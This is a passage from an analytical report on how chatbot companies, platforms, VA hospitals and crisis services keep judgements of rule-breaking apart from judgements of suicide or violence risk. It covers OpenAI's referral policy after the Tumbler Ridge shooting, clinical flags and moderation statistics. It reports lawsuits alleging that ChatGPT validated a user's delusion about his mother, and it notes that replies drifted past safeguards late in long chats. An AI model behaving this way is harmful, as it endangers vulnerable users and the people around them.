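Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account, and that reviewers then considered whether the user had violated the company's policies and whether to refer the account to the police. They found a violation and banned the user, but did not refer the account because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

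The letter does not mention a third question, whether the user needed help. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes a judge describing the shooter as someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". If she wrote this on the account that OpenAI banned, the reviewers had good reason to ask whether she needed help.

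British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If it is true, the classifier worked and the staff responded properly, so a better classifier would not have changed the outcome.

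Altman has told the town he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI did not alert the police. The lawsuits are pending, and survivors and witnesses are suing too. On 3 December 2026, the judge ordered the chat logs to be released five days later, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. The released logs may show how much OpenAI's reviewers could have known about her distress.

### The test for calling the police

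O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 listed changes that OpenAI had made or would make. Reviewers could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts helped with hard cases. OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, local sources of help for users in distress, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its automated systems' thresholds. O'Leary wrote that under the new referral test, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

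In April 2026, OpenAI published looser wording, under which it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not spelled out a plan.

The new test requires a forecast about a person's risk, whereas the old one required a reviewer to check the transcript for planning. This is more like a clinician's judgement of suicide risk, and it has the same problem of false alarms. Clinics and police forces have threat assessment methods for such cases, but they usually have more information than a chat log.

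The Tumbler Ridge attack also doesn't clearly fit the word "imminent", because it came more than seven months after the ban. If OpenAI would refer that account today, then either it interprets "imminent" broadly or it saw signs of a nearer danger that didn't lead to an attack at the time.

### Over 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out how little people can learn from the number. OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser test led to more referrals. It also didn't say which countries the cases came from, how many led to arrests or how many proved baseless.

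OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of discussing, over two months of chats, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before a court released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

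His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is serious because the replies could show whether he was playing out a story, whether he rejected a suggestion or whether the chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI made much the same point in the Raine case, when it complained that selected parts of the chats needed more context. An urgent warning can reasonably be short, but investigators should get the whole conversation before anyone spends 54 days in custody because of the warning.

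The case may still be a success, since it may have saved a child's life, and two months of such messages would be alarming. But it can't be one of the 200 referrals, because 54 days before 13 August is about 20 June, before the quarter began.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to including referral counts by country or any other particular figure. OpenAI can count reports, since its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 about child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Finding out what the police did with each referral would be harder, because they may not tell the company.

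### What a ban changes

A ban withdraws the service from someone who has misused it, and it may interrupt a plan. OpenAI also describes bans as a way to tell users they have crossed a line. But most bans are known only to the company and the user, so the people in danger aren't warned. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the banned user kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

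The company also loses information when it bans a user. A user who stays may write something that reveals a target or a date, but the company can't see what a banned user writes to another chatbot. That is a good reason to decide, before closing the account, whether to contact the police, though it doesn't justify continuing to help someone plan an attack.

A ban helps a victim more when the chatbot is the tool of abuse. In April 2026, a woman asked a California court to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT. She alleged that he had used it to harass and humiliate her and that it had reinforced his delusions about her. He had recently left a mental health facility. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May. The order could remove one means of harassing her,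 but it couldn't treat his delusions or stop him from reaching her in other ways.

Cutting off dangerous answers could save a suicidal user's life, as the Raine family argues. The model can do this by refusing to give them, which leaves the person somewhere to talk. If the model refuses reliably, closing the account goes further than necessary, but the allegations in the Raine case show why a company shouldn't assume that it does.

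In its October post, OpenAI also announced a step short of a ban. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. After several such chats, OpenAI may pause the account. This could interrupt a person who is talking themselves into an attack. It could also affect a parent with unwanted thoughts of hurting their child, who may keep coming back for reassurance. The two users could look alike in a count of violent messages.

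### Sympathy for someone who threatens others

A service can also make the opposite error and treat a dangerous person only as a distressed one. If a user threatens a former partner and the service responds only with a helpline number, that doesn't help the former partner, who doesn't know about the threat.

The closest court case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits, one on behalf of his mother's estate. They allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him and convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". The alleged replies go beyond answering a threat with a helpline number, because they supported the delusion itself. But the case shows how warmth towards a user can endanger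 someone else, especially when the user's distress centres on that person.

A better reply would take the fear seriously without agreeing that the mother was a spy. If the user went on to threaten her, a reviewer would have to consider her safety as well as his. Classifiers that score distress and threats separately make this easier, as long as a high distress score doesn't cancel the review for violence.

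It would also be a mistake to respond to having missed some real threats by reporting to the police every user who is frightened by their own violent thoughts.

### When the report of risk is the abuse

People can also deliberately trigger a protective response for someone who doesn't need it. Reddit lets users report that another user may be suicidal or self-harming, and it then sends that person a private message with crisis resources. Some users file these reports to harass an opponent after an argument, and the opponent receives an official-looking message implying that they are unwell.

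Here, the system has marked the wrong person. The person who made the report is breaking the rules, and the report is no evidence that the recipient is at risk. Reddit sensibly lets recipients report misuse and opt out of further messages, but these options come after the insult has arrived.

A platform could ask a classifier or a moderator to check the reported post before sending a message. That would stop some malicious reports, but it would also delay help for people who need it and miss people whose friends know something the post doesn't show. Since an unwanted message does limited harm, Reddit has a fair argument for sending it quickly and punishing abuse of the tool later.

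The argument doesn't hold for more forceful responses. If a platform sent the police to someone's home because of one stranger's report, harassers could do much more harm with false reports. Alerts to parents or chosen contacts also call for caution, because they could reveal a private matter to the wrong person.

### Should companies refer more users to the police?

The argument for more referrals is that a chatbot company may know about a danger before anyone else does. OpenAI had detected the Tumbler Ridge account months before the attack. Even a large number of wasted police visits may seem minor compared with eight deaths.

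Nobody can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. If OpenAI is right that it found no plan, the police might have found no crime either. Still, a visit could have led to mental health care or prompted an adult to pay closer attention. Even a small chance of success can justify a visit, as long as it is enough to justify all the similar visits to people who would never have hurt anyone.

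The most general objection is privacy, because a company has to scan the conversations of hundreds of millions of people to find a few hundred dangerous users. People who know this may stop confiding in the chatbot. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert quoted in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, warned that human moderation would also raise privacy concerns. Supporters of referral can answer that OpenAI already scans and reviews conversations to enforce its rules, so a referral exposes only a few more people to outside scrutiny. They can add that patients still talk to therapists, who may also have a duty to warn. But a therapist can explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment, while few people read a chatbot's policies before using it.

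False alarms are a harder problem to solve because attackers are so rare. Suppose that 100 of 100 million users are planning an attack. A classifier that caught all 100 and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the others would send about 10,000 harmless people to human review. If reviewers cleared 99% of them, about 100 would still be referred along with the 100 planning an attack, so about half of all referrals would involve harmless people.

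Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do next. A calm visit is a modest burden on a harmless person, but an arrest like that of the 13-year-old in Tennessee is a much heavier one. A company can recommend a welfare check, but it can't control how officers respond, especially when its warning passes through the FBI to another country.

If a user who threatens others is also suicidal, a police referral that mentions only the threat may send armed officers to someone who wants to die. OpenAI generally doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy, which is a reasonable default. But once it has decided to report a threat to others, omitting signs of suicide risk protects very little privacy and leaves the officers less prepared to keep everyone alive, including the user.

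## How do clinics and crisis services keep the two judgements apart?

A hospital can't easily ban a patient who needs treatment, even one who has threatened a nurse. Hospitals, helplines and schools have therefore developed ways to deal with a person's conduct while still protecting that person from danger. Usually, different people judge whether someone has broken the rules and whether they are at risk, and record those judgements in different places.

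### Six questions about suicide

The Columbia scale (C-SSRS), which Krishnan and colleagues adapted for their benchmark of Reddit posts, began as a set of questions to ask a person directly. The 2026 version of Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* form for emergency departments has six questions and links each answer to a response.

| The patient says yes to | The hospital's response |
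|---|---|
| 1. Wishing to be dead or not to wake up | Referral to mental health care at discharge |
| 2. Thoughts of killing themselves | Referral at discharge |
| 3. Thinking about how they might do it | Referral at discharge |
| 4. Some intention of acting on the thoughts | Immediate alert to a doctor or mental health staff, and safety precautions |
| 5. Working out a plan and intending to carry it out | Immediate alert and safety precautions |
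| 6. An attempt or preparations, over three months ago | Referral at discharge |
| 6. An attempt or preparations, in the past three months | Immediate alert and safety precautions |

A patient who answers no to question 2 skips to question 6, because someone who denies having suicidal thoughts this month may still have attempted suicide a few weeks ago.

According to Columbia University's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, anyone can ask the questions, not just clinicians. The patient's answers provide the evidence, and the form's grades determine how urgent the response should be. Columbia University also has versions for police, prisons and schools, and advises each setting to adapt the next steps to its own resources. A school with no doctor on site can therefore use the same grades as a hospital but respond to them differently.

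None of the questions is about other people or whether the patient has behaved badly, and no grade leads to a penalty. A patient who punched a porter on the way in gets the same grade as a polite patient who gives the same answers.

A single message can leave all six C-SSRS questions unanswered. A nurse who heard "I hurt myself again last night and nobody knows" would still have to ask whether the person had meant to end their life. If they hadn't, they might truthfully answer no to all six questions and still need care for the injury and whatever led to it. If a classifier assigns the message a C-SSRS grade, that grade is a guess about what the person would have told the nurse.

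A positive answer normally leads to a fuller assessment. At hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a licensed clinician must then complete a comprehensive evaluation, according to *Noncompliance with Suicide Prevention Policies at the Overton Brooks VA Medical Center* (2024), a report by the department's inspector general. The US National Institute of Mental Health's *Suicide Risk Screening Pathway* for young people in emergency departments has three steps. The first screen takes about 20 seconds and uses a different set of questions, the ASQ. Patients who screen positive get a safety assessment of about ten minutes, and those who still cause concern get a full evaluation. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first step because clearing one takes only about ten minutes of conversation.

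### Separate flags for threats and suicide risk

The VA treats former members of the US military, and its hospitals share a system of warnings, or flags, that appear when staff open a patient's record. *Managing Risk and Care* (2025) lists three national flags: disruptive or threatening behaviour, high suicide risk, and patients who may wander off or go missing. The current policy, Directive 1166, dates from November 2023 and is due for renewal in November 2028, according to the Veterans Health Administration's *Directives* page. It replaced two older directives, one on suicide flags and one on flags in general.

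Under the directive, staff may place a flag only if colleagues need the information from the first moment they deal with the patient, and only if the risk outweighs the loss of privacy. Beyond that, the two flags work quite differently:

| | Behaviour flag | Suicide flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Disruptive or threatening conduct | Clinical signs of high suicide risk |
| **Who manages it** | A committee on disruptive behaviour, through the hospital's Chief of Staff | A suicide prevention coordinator, after a clinician's referral |
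| **Review** | At least every two years | At least every 90 days |
| **What follows** | A warning and advice to staff | Four mental health appointments in 30 days, then one a month |

*Suicide Mortality Among Veterans Health Administration Care Recipients* (2021), a study of patients with suicide flags, describes the coordinator's role and the 90-day review. The two-year review for behaviour flags appears in a software entry published by WorldVistA, which maintains an open version of the VA's record system. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Patient Record Flags (PRF) User Guide* (2019) shows that reminders to review the two flags also go to different groups of staff.

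The shorter interval makes sense for suicide risk, which can change within days. But two years is a long time to leave a behaviour flag unexamined, because the flag is also a prediction of how the patient will behave. A patient who threatened someone during a bad reaction to a drug may be calm a month later.

Removing a suicide flag is also a clinical decision. The coordinator should consult the people treating the patient, and the Department of Veterans Affairs template requires a reason for the removal. The patient then gets supportive letters every month for at least a year, so that contact doesn't end abruptly. The committee reviews and removes behaviour flags, and veterans can ask for either kind of flag to be changed or removed.

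#### Restricting a patient without refusing care

A behaviour flag warns staff but doesn't limit what a patient may do. To set limits, the hospital needs a written order under a federal regulation. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Responding to Disruptive Patients* (2010) replaced a 1973 rule that relied on discipline, including the loss of passes to leave the hospital. The department said its policy now opposed using punishment to manage disruptive patients.

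Under the 2010 regulation, the Chief of Staff or a clinician acting for them decides on any restriction. They must consider all the relevant facts, including whether the behaviour comes from the patient's fears or perceived needs. The order must be "narrowly tailored" to the behaviour, and the patient gets a copy with instructions for appealing. An appeal goes to a regional director, who has 30 days to decide, and the restriction stays in force until then.

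The hospital may limit appointments to certain hours, use a room near an exit, choose which staff see the patient or require a police escort. It may also let a clinician end a visit immediately if the patient behaves in certain ways. But it must keep offering all the care the patient needs and is entitled to.

Suppose a veteran threatens a receptionist and tells a doctor the same day that he plans to kill himself. He could get one flag for the threat and another for suicide risk, and a police officer could escort him to each of his four appointments. His conduct changes how the hospital provides his care, but it doesn't reduce the amount he gets. For someone who is both threatening others and at risk, this is much better than closing their account, though it costs a great deal more.

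#### Where the flags still overlap

The two judgements aren't completely separate. WorldVistA's entry for the behaviour flag covers patients whose behaviour or characteristics may pose a threat "either to their safety, the safety of other ...", or to the delivery of care. "Their" could mean the staff or the patients themselves. If it means the patients, someone who is a danger only to himself could get the flag meant for people who threaten others.

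Anyone who opens the record can also see both flags, including staff who wouldn't normally need the information. *Managing Risk and Care* quotes a 2013 VA user guide that called flags potentially "ethically problematic" because they stigmatise patients and expose private information. About 20,000 flags were active in November 2025, but the VA had no central data on how often staff removed them, so it's hard to tell how many were no longer needed.

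Patients have a stronger right to know about a suicide flag than about a behaviour flag. Coordinators must tell a patient when they add or remove a suicide flag. For behaviour flags, VA OIG found some years ago that staff weren't informing patients as policy then required. The VA official responsible for preventing workplace violence decided to change the policy because telling patients could put clinicians at risk, and the inspectors agreed that only patients under restriction orders needed to be told. The danger to staff is real, but patients who don't know about a flag can't contest it.

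### Rating several dangers side by side

Psychiatric hospitals often need to judge more than two risks at once. Clinicians in British Columbia developed the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability (START), which covers seven: violence, suicide, self-harm, self-neglect, substance abuse, leaving without permission and being victimised.

A clinical team first rates 20 aspects of the patient's life, such as relationships, impulse control and coping. It rates each one twice, once as a strength and once as a vulnerability. A patient can have loyal friends who visit every week and also bring him drugs, so a single rating for "relationships" would miss either the support or the harm. The team then judges each of the seven risks as low, moderate or high for the coming weeks or months. It makes these judgements without a formula for combining the 20 ratings, and writes a plan to manage the risks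 it has found.

One of the 20 aspects in START is how well the patient follows rules. Rule-breaking is therefore evidence about risk, and the team has to decide what it means for each patient. For example, refusing to return to the ward at night might suggest a risk of violence, a risk of running away or fear of another patient.

Separate ratings are especially useful when someone is both dangerous and vulnerable. A patient who provokes fights on the ward may be at high risk of hurting someone and also of being beaten up. With a single "high risk" label, staff might watch him for violence but fail to protect him from others.

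START has seven ratings, and research supports the one for violence better than the ones for self-neglect and victimisation, partly because hospitals record assaults more consistently than neglect or bullying. The assessment also relies on a team that sees the patient daily, which outpatient clinics and websites don't have.

### Difficult callers on crisis lines

A crisis line has fewer options than a hospital. The worker can't see the caller, may not know their name and can do little except keep talking, call for emergency help or hang up. Some callers are abusive and some ring for sexual gratification. On many lines, a small group of people makes a large share of the calls, so others have to wait.

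Policies differ between services, but workers commonly respond to abuse by telling the caller which behaviour has to stop and asking whether they are safe. If the caller is in danger, the worker tries to continue or brings in a supervisor. If there is no sign of danger and the abuse goes on, the worker can end the call. That decision normally applies only to that call, so if the same person rings again an hour later, the next worker should ask about safety again.

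When someone calls very often, a supervisor may protect the service's time by drawing up a plan that limits the number or length of calls, or by arranging for one worker to speak to the caller at set times. The limit applies only to ordinary conversations. If the caller reports new suicidal intent, the worker carries out a full assessment regardless of the plan, because a frequent caller may still be in danger.

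These rules are hard for workers to follow. They have to put a sincere question about suicide to someone who has just insulted them, and listen to the answer. A worker who has heard the same person threaten suicide forty times may pay less attention to the next call, which could be the serious one. Callers can also learn that mentioning suicide stops the worker from ending the call. Some will exploit that, but this usually wastes only a few minutes, while refusing to believe them could lead to a death.

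A crisis line also has to pass people on to services that can see them. When a veteran calls the Veterans Crisis Line, a responder handles the immediate crisis and sends a request to the suicide prevention team at a local VA hospital. Someone from that team then calls the veteran and should reassess the risk, because it may have changed since the first call.

### Investigating a threat

Schools and employers sometimes use threat assessment, a method for judging whether someone who has alarmed others is likely to hurt them. A school's team usually includes an administrator and a counsellor or psychologist, and often a police officer. They interview the student and witnesses to find out whether the student has a grievance, a plan or access to weapons, and whether there are adults the student trusts.

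Threat assessors distinguish between making a threat, which is an act and often breaks the rules, and posing a threat, which is a condition they have to infer from a pattern of evidence. Many students who make threats never intend to carry them out, and some attackers never threaten their victims directly. The distinction is similar to the one between a policy violation and a user at risk, except that in threat assessment the risk is to other people.

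In a widely used model that Dewey Cornell and colleagues developed at the University of Virginia, a school team first decides whether a student's threat is transient or substantive. A transient threat is a joke or an angry outburst that the student can explain and take back. A threat is substantive if the student still intends to harm someone. In the most serious cases, school staff warn and protect the intended victims while a mental health professional evaluates the student, including for suicide risk. The principal can still discipline the student, but this doesn't replace the safety plan.

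If such a team had assessed the 13-year-old in Tennessee who was arrested over a joke, it would have talked to her and her friends first. It might well have judged the threat transient within hours.

There is good reason to ask about suicide during these inquiries. A 2002 study by the US Secret Service and Department of Education found that 78% of 41 school attackers had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. But that figure doesn't show how many suicidal students become attackers, and almost none do.

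Threat assessors also warn schools not to rely on expulsion. An expelled student may have more time and a stronger grievance, with fewer adults watching. The same argument applies to banning a chatbot user, although a school generally knows where the student lives and can stay in touch with the parents.

In a workplace, the team may include managers, security staff, a lawyer and an outside psychologist. Managers decide whether the employee broke a rule, while the psychologist assesses the danger to the employee and others. Confidential counselling is often available too. It helps if someone other than the psychologist provides it, because the psychologist reports to the employer. An employee who could lose their job over their answers has a reason to hide suicidal thoughts.

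### When the procedures fail

Keeping separate records doesn't help much if nobody acts on them. The inspector general's report on the Overton Brooks hospital in Louisiana describes a patient who was admitted after a suicide attempt and made two more attempts in intensive care. Staff set a suicide flag. In the month after the patient left, the suicide prevention team tried twice to reach them and failed. The team then concluded that the risk had fallen and removed the flag, 82 days after it was set, without consulting anyone who had treated the patient.

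A patient who doesn't answer the phone may be better, busy or in much greater danger, so silence isn't evidence of recovery. A company could mistake silence for recovery if it closed a safety case because a user had stopped writing about suicide.

Another patient had called the Veterans Crisis Line for help with housing and mentioned suicidal thoughts and access to lethal means. The crisis line recognised the danger, but the member of the hospital's suicide prevention team who reached the patient four days later had missed "some crucial details" in the crisis line's notes. The staff member asked whether the patient wanted to die but didn't use the C-SSRS, ask about access to means or record a risk assessment. The patient died by suicide less than a week later.

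Staffing was part of the problem. Under the VA's workload formula, the hospital needed 3.87 coordinators in addition to the programme manager. It had three clinical staff, including the manager.

VA OIG's *Alleged Deficiencies in Mental Health Care Prior to a Death by Suicide*, a report on the VA's San Diego hospital, found no clear national requirements for removing a suicide flag. By the time the Louisiana team removed its patient's flag in 2023, the VA had issued a notice on the process, and policy at the team's own hospital required consultation. The manager knew this but couldn't explain why there had been no consultation.

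VA OIG's *Review of Care Provided to a Patient Who Died by Suicide* (2026) describes another failure, at the Marion hospital in Illinois. Staff set a suicide flag on the patient's record in 2022 and again in 2023, then removed the second flag in early 2024, a few months before the patient died. There is no record that they told the patient about any of these changes, and the hospital had no procedure for doing so. The inspectors point out that the patient may not have understood why staff had been calling so often or why the calls suddenly became rare.

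Behaviour flags are supposed to warn staff of patients who might be an immediate threat, but they too have been delayed. VA OIG's *Management of Disruptive Patient Behavior at VA Medical Facilities* (2013) found that 30 sampled facilities took a median of 30 days to assign flags in 2011, and one took 469 days. The figures are old, but they show that flags can be out of date when the process for assigning them is slow.

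### Who gets a behaviour flag

Behaviour flags also depend on which patients staff see as threatening. *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* found that flags were rare in the emergency departments of a large urban health system, but that Black patients had them more often than White patients.

Flagged patients of both races got fewer basic tests, had longer treatment times and were more likely to go home than to stay in hospital. Some of this may reflect why they came, since a patient who visits often may have had the same tests the week before. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without frequent visitors and people with sickle cell disease, a painful condition much more common among Black Americans. Among the remaining flagged patients, Black patients still received less testing and treatment than White patients, and more left before a full evaluation.

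The study can't show that the flags caused the difference. Doctors may spend less time with flagged Black patients, those patients may feel unwelcome and leave, or the two groups may have had different medical problems. But a patient who leaves before a full evaluation may also leave before anyone asks about suicide, so a warning about conduct could make staff less likely to notice that the patient is at risk.

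*Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* also found racial inequities in the flagging of children in hospital. The researchers suggest that bias and the way hospitals operate both contribute. They say the differences may reveal "who is being perceived as causing trouble" and don't indicate which groups are more likely to be violent. Without an independent record of what each family did, we can't tell from the flags how much of the difference comes from behaviour and how much from perception.

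If a company trained a classifier on old behaviour flags, its labels would have this problem. The classifier could reproduce the flags perfectly and still treat two people differently for the same conduct.

### How well suicide scales predict

A clinician can use the C-SSRS as intended and still be wrong about who will die by suicide. Kelly Posner, who led its development, argues in NewYork-Presbyterian's *Preventing Suicide on a Worldwide Scale* that the evidence for it is strong, citing more than 600 studies, 50 of which support its ability to predict. In one, a Swedish study of 18,000 psychiatric emergency patients, the screener "robustly" predicted death by suicide.

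Such a result can be true but of little help in deciding about one patient. Suppose 10 of 10,000 emergency patients will die by suicide in the next month, and a scale puts 1,000 patients in its highest-risk group, including 7 of the 10. The risk in that group is 0.7%, about 21 times the risk among everyone else. Statistically, the scale predicts suicide very well, but 993 of the 1,000 will not die by suicide that month, and 3 of the 10 deaths will be among patients the scale placed lower.

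*Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. A history of depression, for example, helps little in predicting who will die by suicide. Most of the studies tested single factors over long periods, so direct questions about intent may still work better over a week or a month.

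In 2022, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, told clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also told them not to use scales, or a general rating of low, medium or high risk, to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It recommends assessing what each person needs and how to keep them safe. A low score can do serious harm if staff use it as a reason to turn away someone who has just hurt themselves.

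The American emergency form doesn't entirely conflict with this advice. Everyone who gives a positive answer is offered some help, and the grades mainly determine how quickly they get it. The form would conflict with the advice if a hospital treated six negative answers as proof that a patient who had self-harmed needed nothing. START's ratings could be misused in the same way, though they are meant to help a team plan care.

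VA OIG's *Inadequate Staff Training and Lack of Oversight Contribute to VHA's Suicide Risk* (2024) notes that a national work group found too little evidence to say whether screening for suicide risk is effective. The best reason in the report to try it is that some 84% of people who died by suicide had received health care in the previous year, and about half of them had no mental health diagnosis. A hospital that screened only its psychiatric patients would miss many of those without a diagnosis.

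### One phrase for two dangers

The law often combines the two judgements, even where clinicians keep them separate. Many American laws on involuntary treatment apply to a person who is a "danger to self or others". The combined phrase works for a court deciding whether the state may hold someone against their will, because either danger can justify that.

The legal phrase "danger to self or others" describes a patient poorly. A nurse who reads only that phrase can't tell whether to remove dangerous objects from the room or keep other patients out of it. Hospitals therefore need to record which danger they found and why. A developer who copied the phrase into a taxonomy would create another category that merges the two dangers.

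### What a classifier can borrow

The most useful lesson from the VA is that each judgement needs its own evidence, its own person in charge and its own review date. A classifier can provide separate scores, but a company has to decide who will act on each one and when it expires. A suicide-risk flag from last year shouldn't determine how a service treats someone today. A record that the same user threatened a neighbour may need to last longer, though the user should be able to challenge it.

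A classifier could also follow START by giving separate ratings for a user's risk of suicide, of hurting someone and of being hurt, without combining them into one total. Each rating would be based on much weaker evidence than a ward team has, so copying START's seven categories wouldn't make the ratings as good as the team's.

Clinical methods rely heavily on the conversation after the first warning sign. If a patient says, "I can't do this any more," a nurse can ask what "this" is. A classifier has to score the words it receives. A chatbot could ask the question and let the classifier score the answer, but the user may close the window first. A nurse can also notice that a patient is drunk, injured or looking at the partner in the room before answering.

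Clinicians also usually know more about a person's history than a chatbot company does. The VA's flags follow a veteran from one hospital to another, along with records of diagnoses and earlier suicide attempts. A chatbot company may have only an account, which a whole family could share or a child could have opened with a false age.

The duty of care is the hardest part for an AI company to copy. When a VA hospital restricts a dangerous patient, it still has to treat him, and when a clinician wrongly thinks someone is suicidal, the clinician is still there to notice the mistake. A company can flag rule-breaking and risk separately and then close the account, leaving nobody responsible for the person it flagged.

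## How do platforms and AI companies handle the two?

Meta, TikTok, OpenAI and Anthropic all forbid users to promote self-harm but let them talk about their own. The companies differ more in what they do after a classifier flags something. Facebook may send emergency services to the author of a post, Claude shows a banner, and ChatGPT can alert a friend the user named in advance.

### Rules for posts

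Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram forbid content that celebrates or promotes suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, but allow people to describe their own experience and ask for support. Meta removes graphic images of self-injury and puts a warning screen over some milder ones, such as healed scars. Since 2024, it has also hidden posts about a person's struggle with self-harm from teenagers, even if they follow that person. This protects young readers, but it may also keep a 16-year-old's post about hurting herself from the friends most likely to notice.

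TikTok allows users to talk about recovery and how to get help, but it forbids them from promoting suicide or self-harm or sharing plans for either. A user who posts a plan breaks this rule, and the same words would trigger an immediate alert on the Columbia emergency form. TikTok has good reason to remove the post, since other vulnerable people may see it. The company also offers support resources and may contact emergency services if someone is in immediate danger, so breaking the rule doesn't cut the user off from help. Removing the post does more harm if it also counts towards a ban.

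Live video is harder because it sets the broadcaster's safety against the viewers' more directly than most other cases do. According to internal guidelines that the Guardian published in 2017, Facebook told moderators to leave up a broadcast of someone attempting self-harm while there was still a chance to help them, and to remove it afterwards. Facebook didn't want to punish people in distress, and ending the broadcast could have cut them off from the only people who knew what was happening. But leaving it up meant that viewers might watch someone die.

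### A separate queue for users in crisis

In 2017, Facebook introduced a classifier to find posts and live videos that suggested suicidal intent. It used the comments as well as the post, because a friend who asks "Are you OK?" often knows whether the author is joking. Specially trained reviewers read the most urgent cases first. They could send the author support material or ask local emergency services to check on them.

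Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in November 2018 that the system had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people in a year. Companies seldom publish figures on people helped rather than content removed. The figure doesn't show how many of those people were in danger or what happened when emergency workers reached them. Facebook left the European Union out of the scheme because of data protection rules.

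In February 2026, Instagram announced that it would alert parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. These searches don't break any rule, so the alerts are only meant to protect the teenager. Requiring several searches avoids alarming parents over a single homework search, but a teenager in danger may search only once.

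### What public figures count

Since September 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to file a "statement of reasons" in a public database for each relevant moderation decision. The Molly Rose Foundation's *How effectively do social networks moderate suicide and self-harm content?* analyses 12.2 million of these decisions from six platforms, up to April 2024. The foundation is a British charity set up in memory of Molly Russell, who died at 14 after seeing a large amount of self-harm content online. In the database, "self-harm" includes suicide and eating disorders.

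| Platform | Decisions on self-harm content | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 9,004,437 | 74% |
| TikTok | 2,892,658 | 24% |
| Facebook | 157,891 | 1.3% |
| Instagram | 117,615 | 1.0% |
| X | 16,705 | 0.1% |
| Snapchat | 5,282 | 0.04% |

In 84% of the self-harm decisions in the database, the platform removed the content. A statement of reasons explains a restriction to the user it affects, so a platform has no reason to file one for a helpline message, which restricts nothing. The database would therefore include a suicidal post that an automated system deleted without sending help, but not one that a reviewer left up while getting its author an ambulance.

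The figures don't measure the number of people either. When Pinterest finds that a post breaks its rules, automated systems look for the same content elsewhere, so one image can produce many decisions. Instagram's filings list only removals and account closures, leaving out restrictions such as the warning screens that Molly Rose Foundation found it using.

The foundation argues that Meta's low numbers raise serious questions about its efforts. The numbers could also result from a policy of leaving disclosures up, and the database can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. But the foundation's earlier research supports its suspicion. It found that one in eight Instagram posts under well-known self-harm hashtags actively promoted suicide or self-harm. Meta's own figures are also inconsistent, since in early 2024 Facebook's filings contained only 7.6% of the decisions that the foundation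 expected from the company's voluntary reports, and Instagram's contained 8.5%.

Removing a year-old post can still protect readers, but if its author was asking for help, the decision comes a year late. In a sample week, 94% of TikTok's decisions concerned content posted the same day, while 23% of Pinterest's concerned content at least a year old.

### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI separates cases mainly by who might get hurt.

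OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with digital fingerprints of known material) to find users who may harm others. Trained staff review the flagged activity and any pattern over time. If they find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria and can lead to a police referral.

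The chatbot itself handles most of the response to self-harm. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with support. ChatGPT directs Americans to the 988 crisis line, British users to Samaritans and people elsewhere to an international directory. Classifiers also check the model's replies and block those that go against its training, with stricter settings for minors and people who haven't logged in. A flag from one of these classifiers identifies a problem with the reply and doesn't show whether the user broke a rule.

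The drawback is that the user's protection depends on the model behaving well throughout the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that went against its safeguards. A human reviewer could catch that change, but the self-harm track had no general system of human review at the time.

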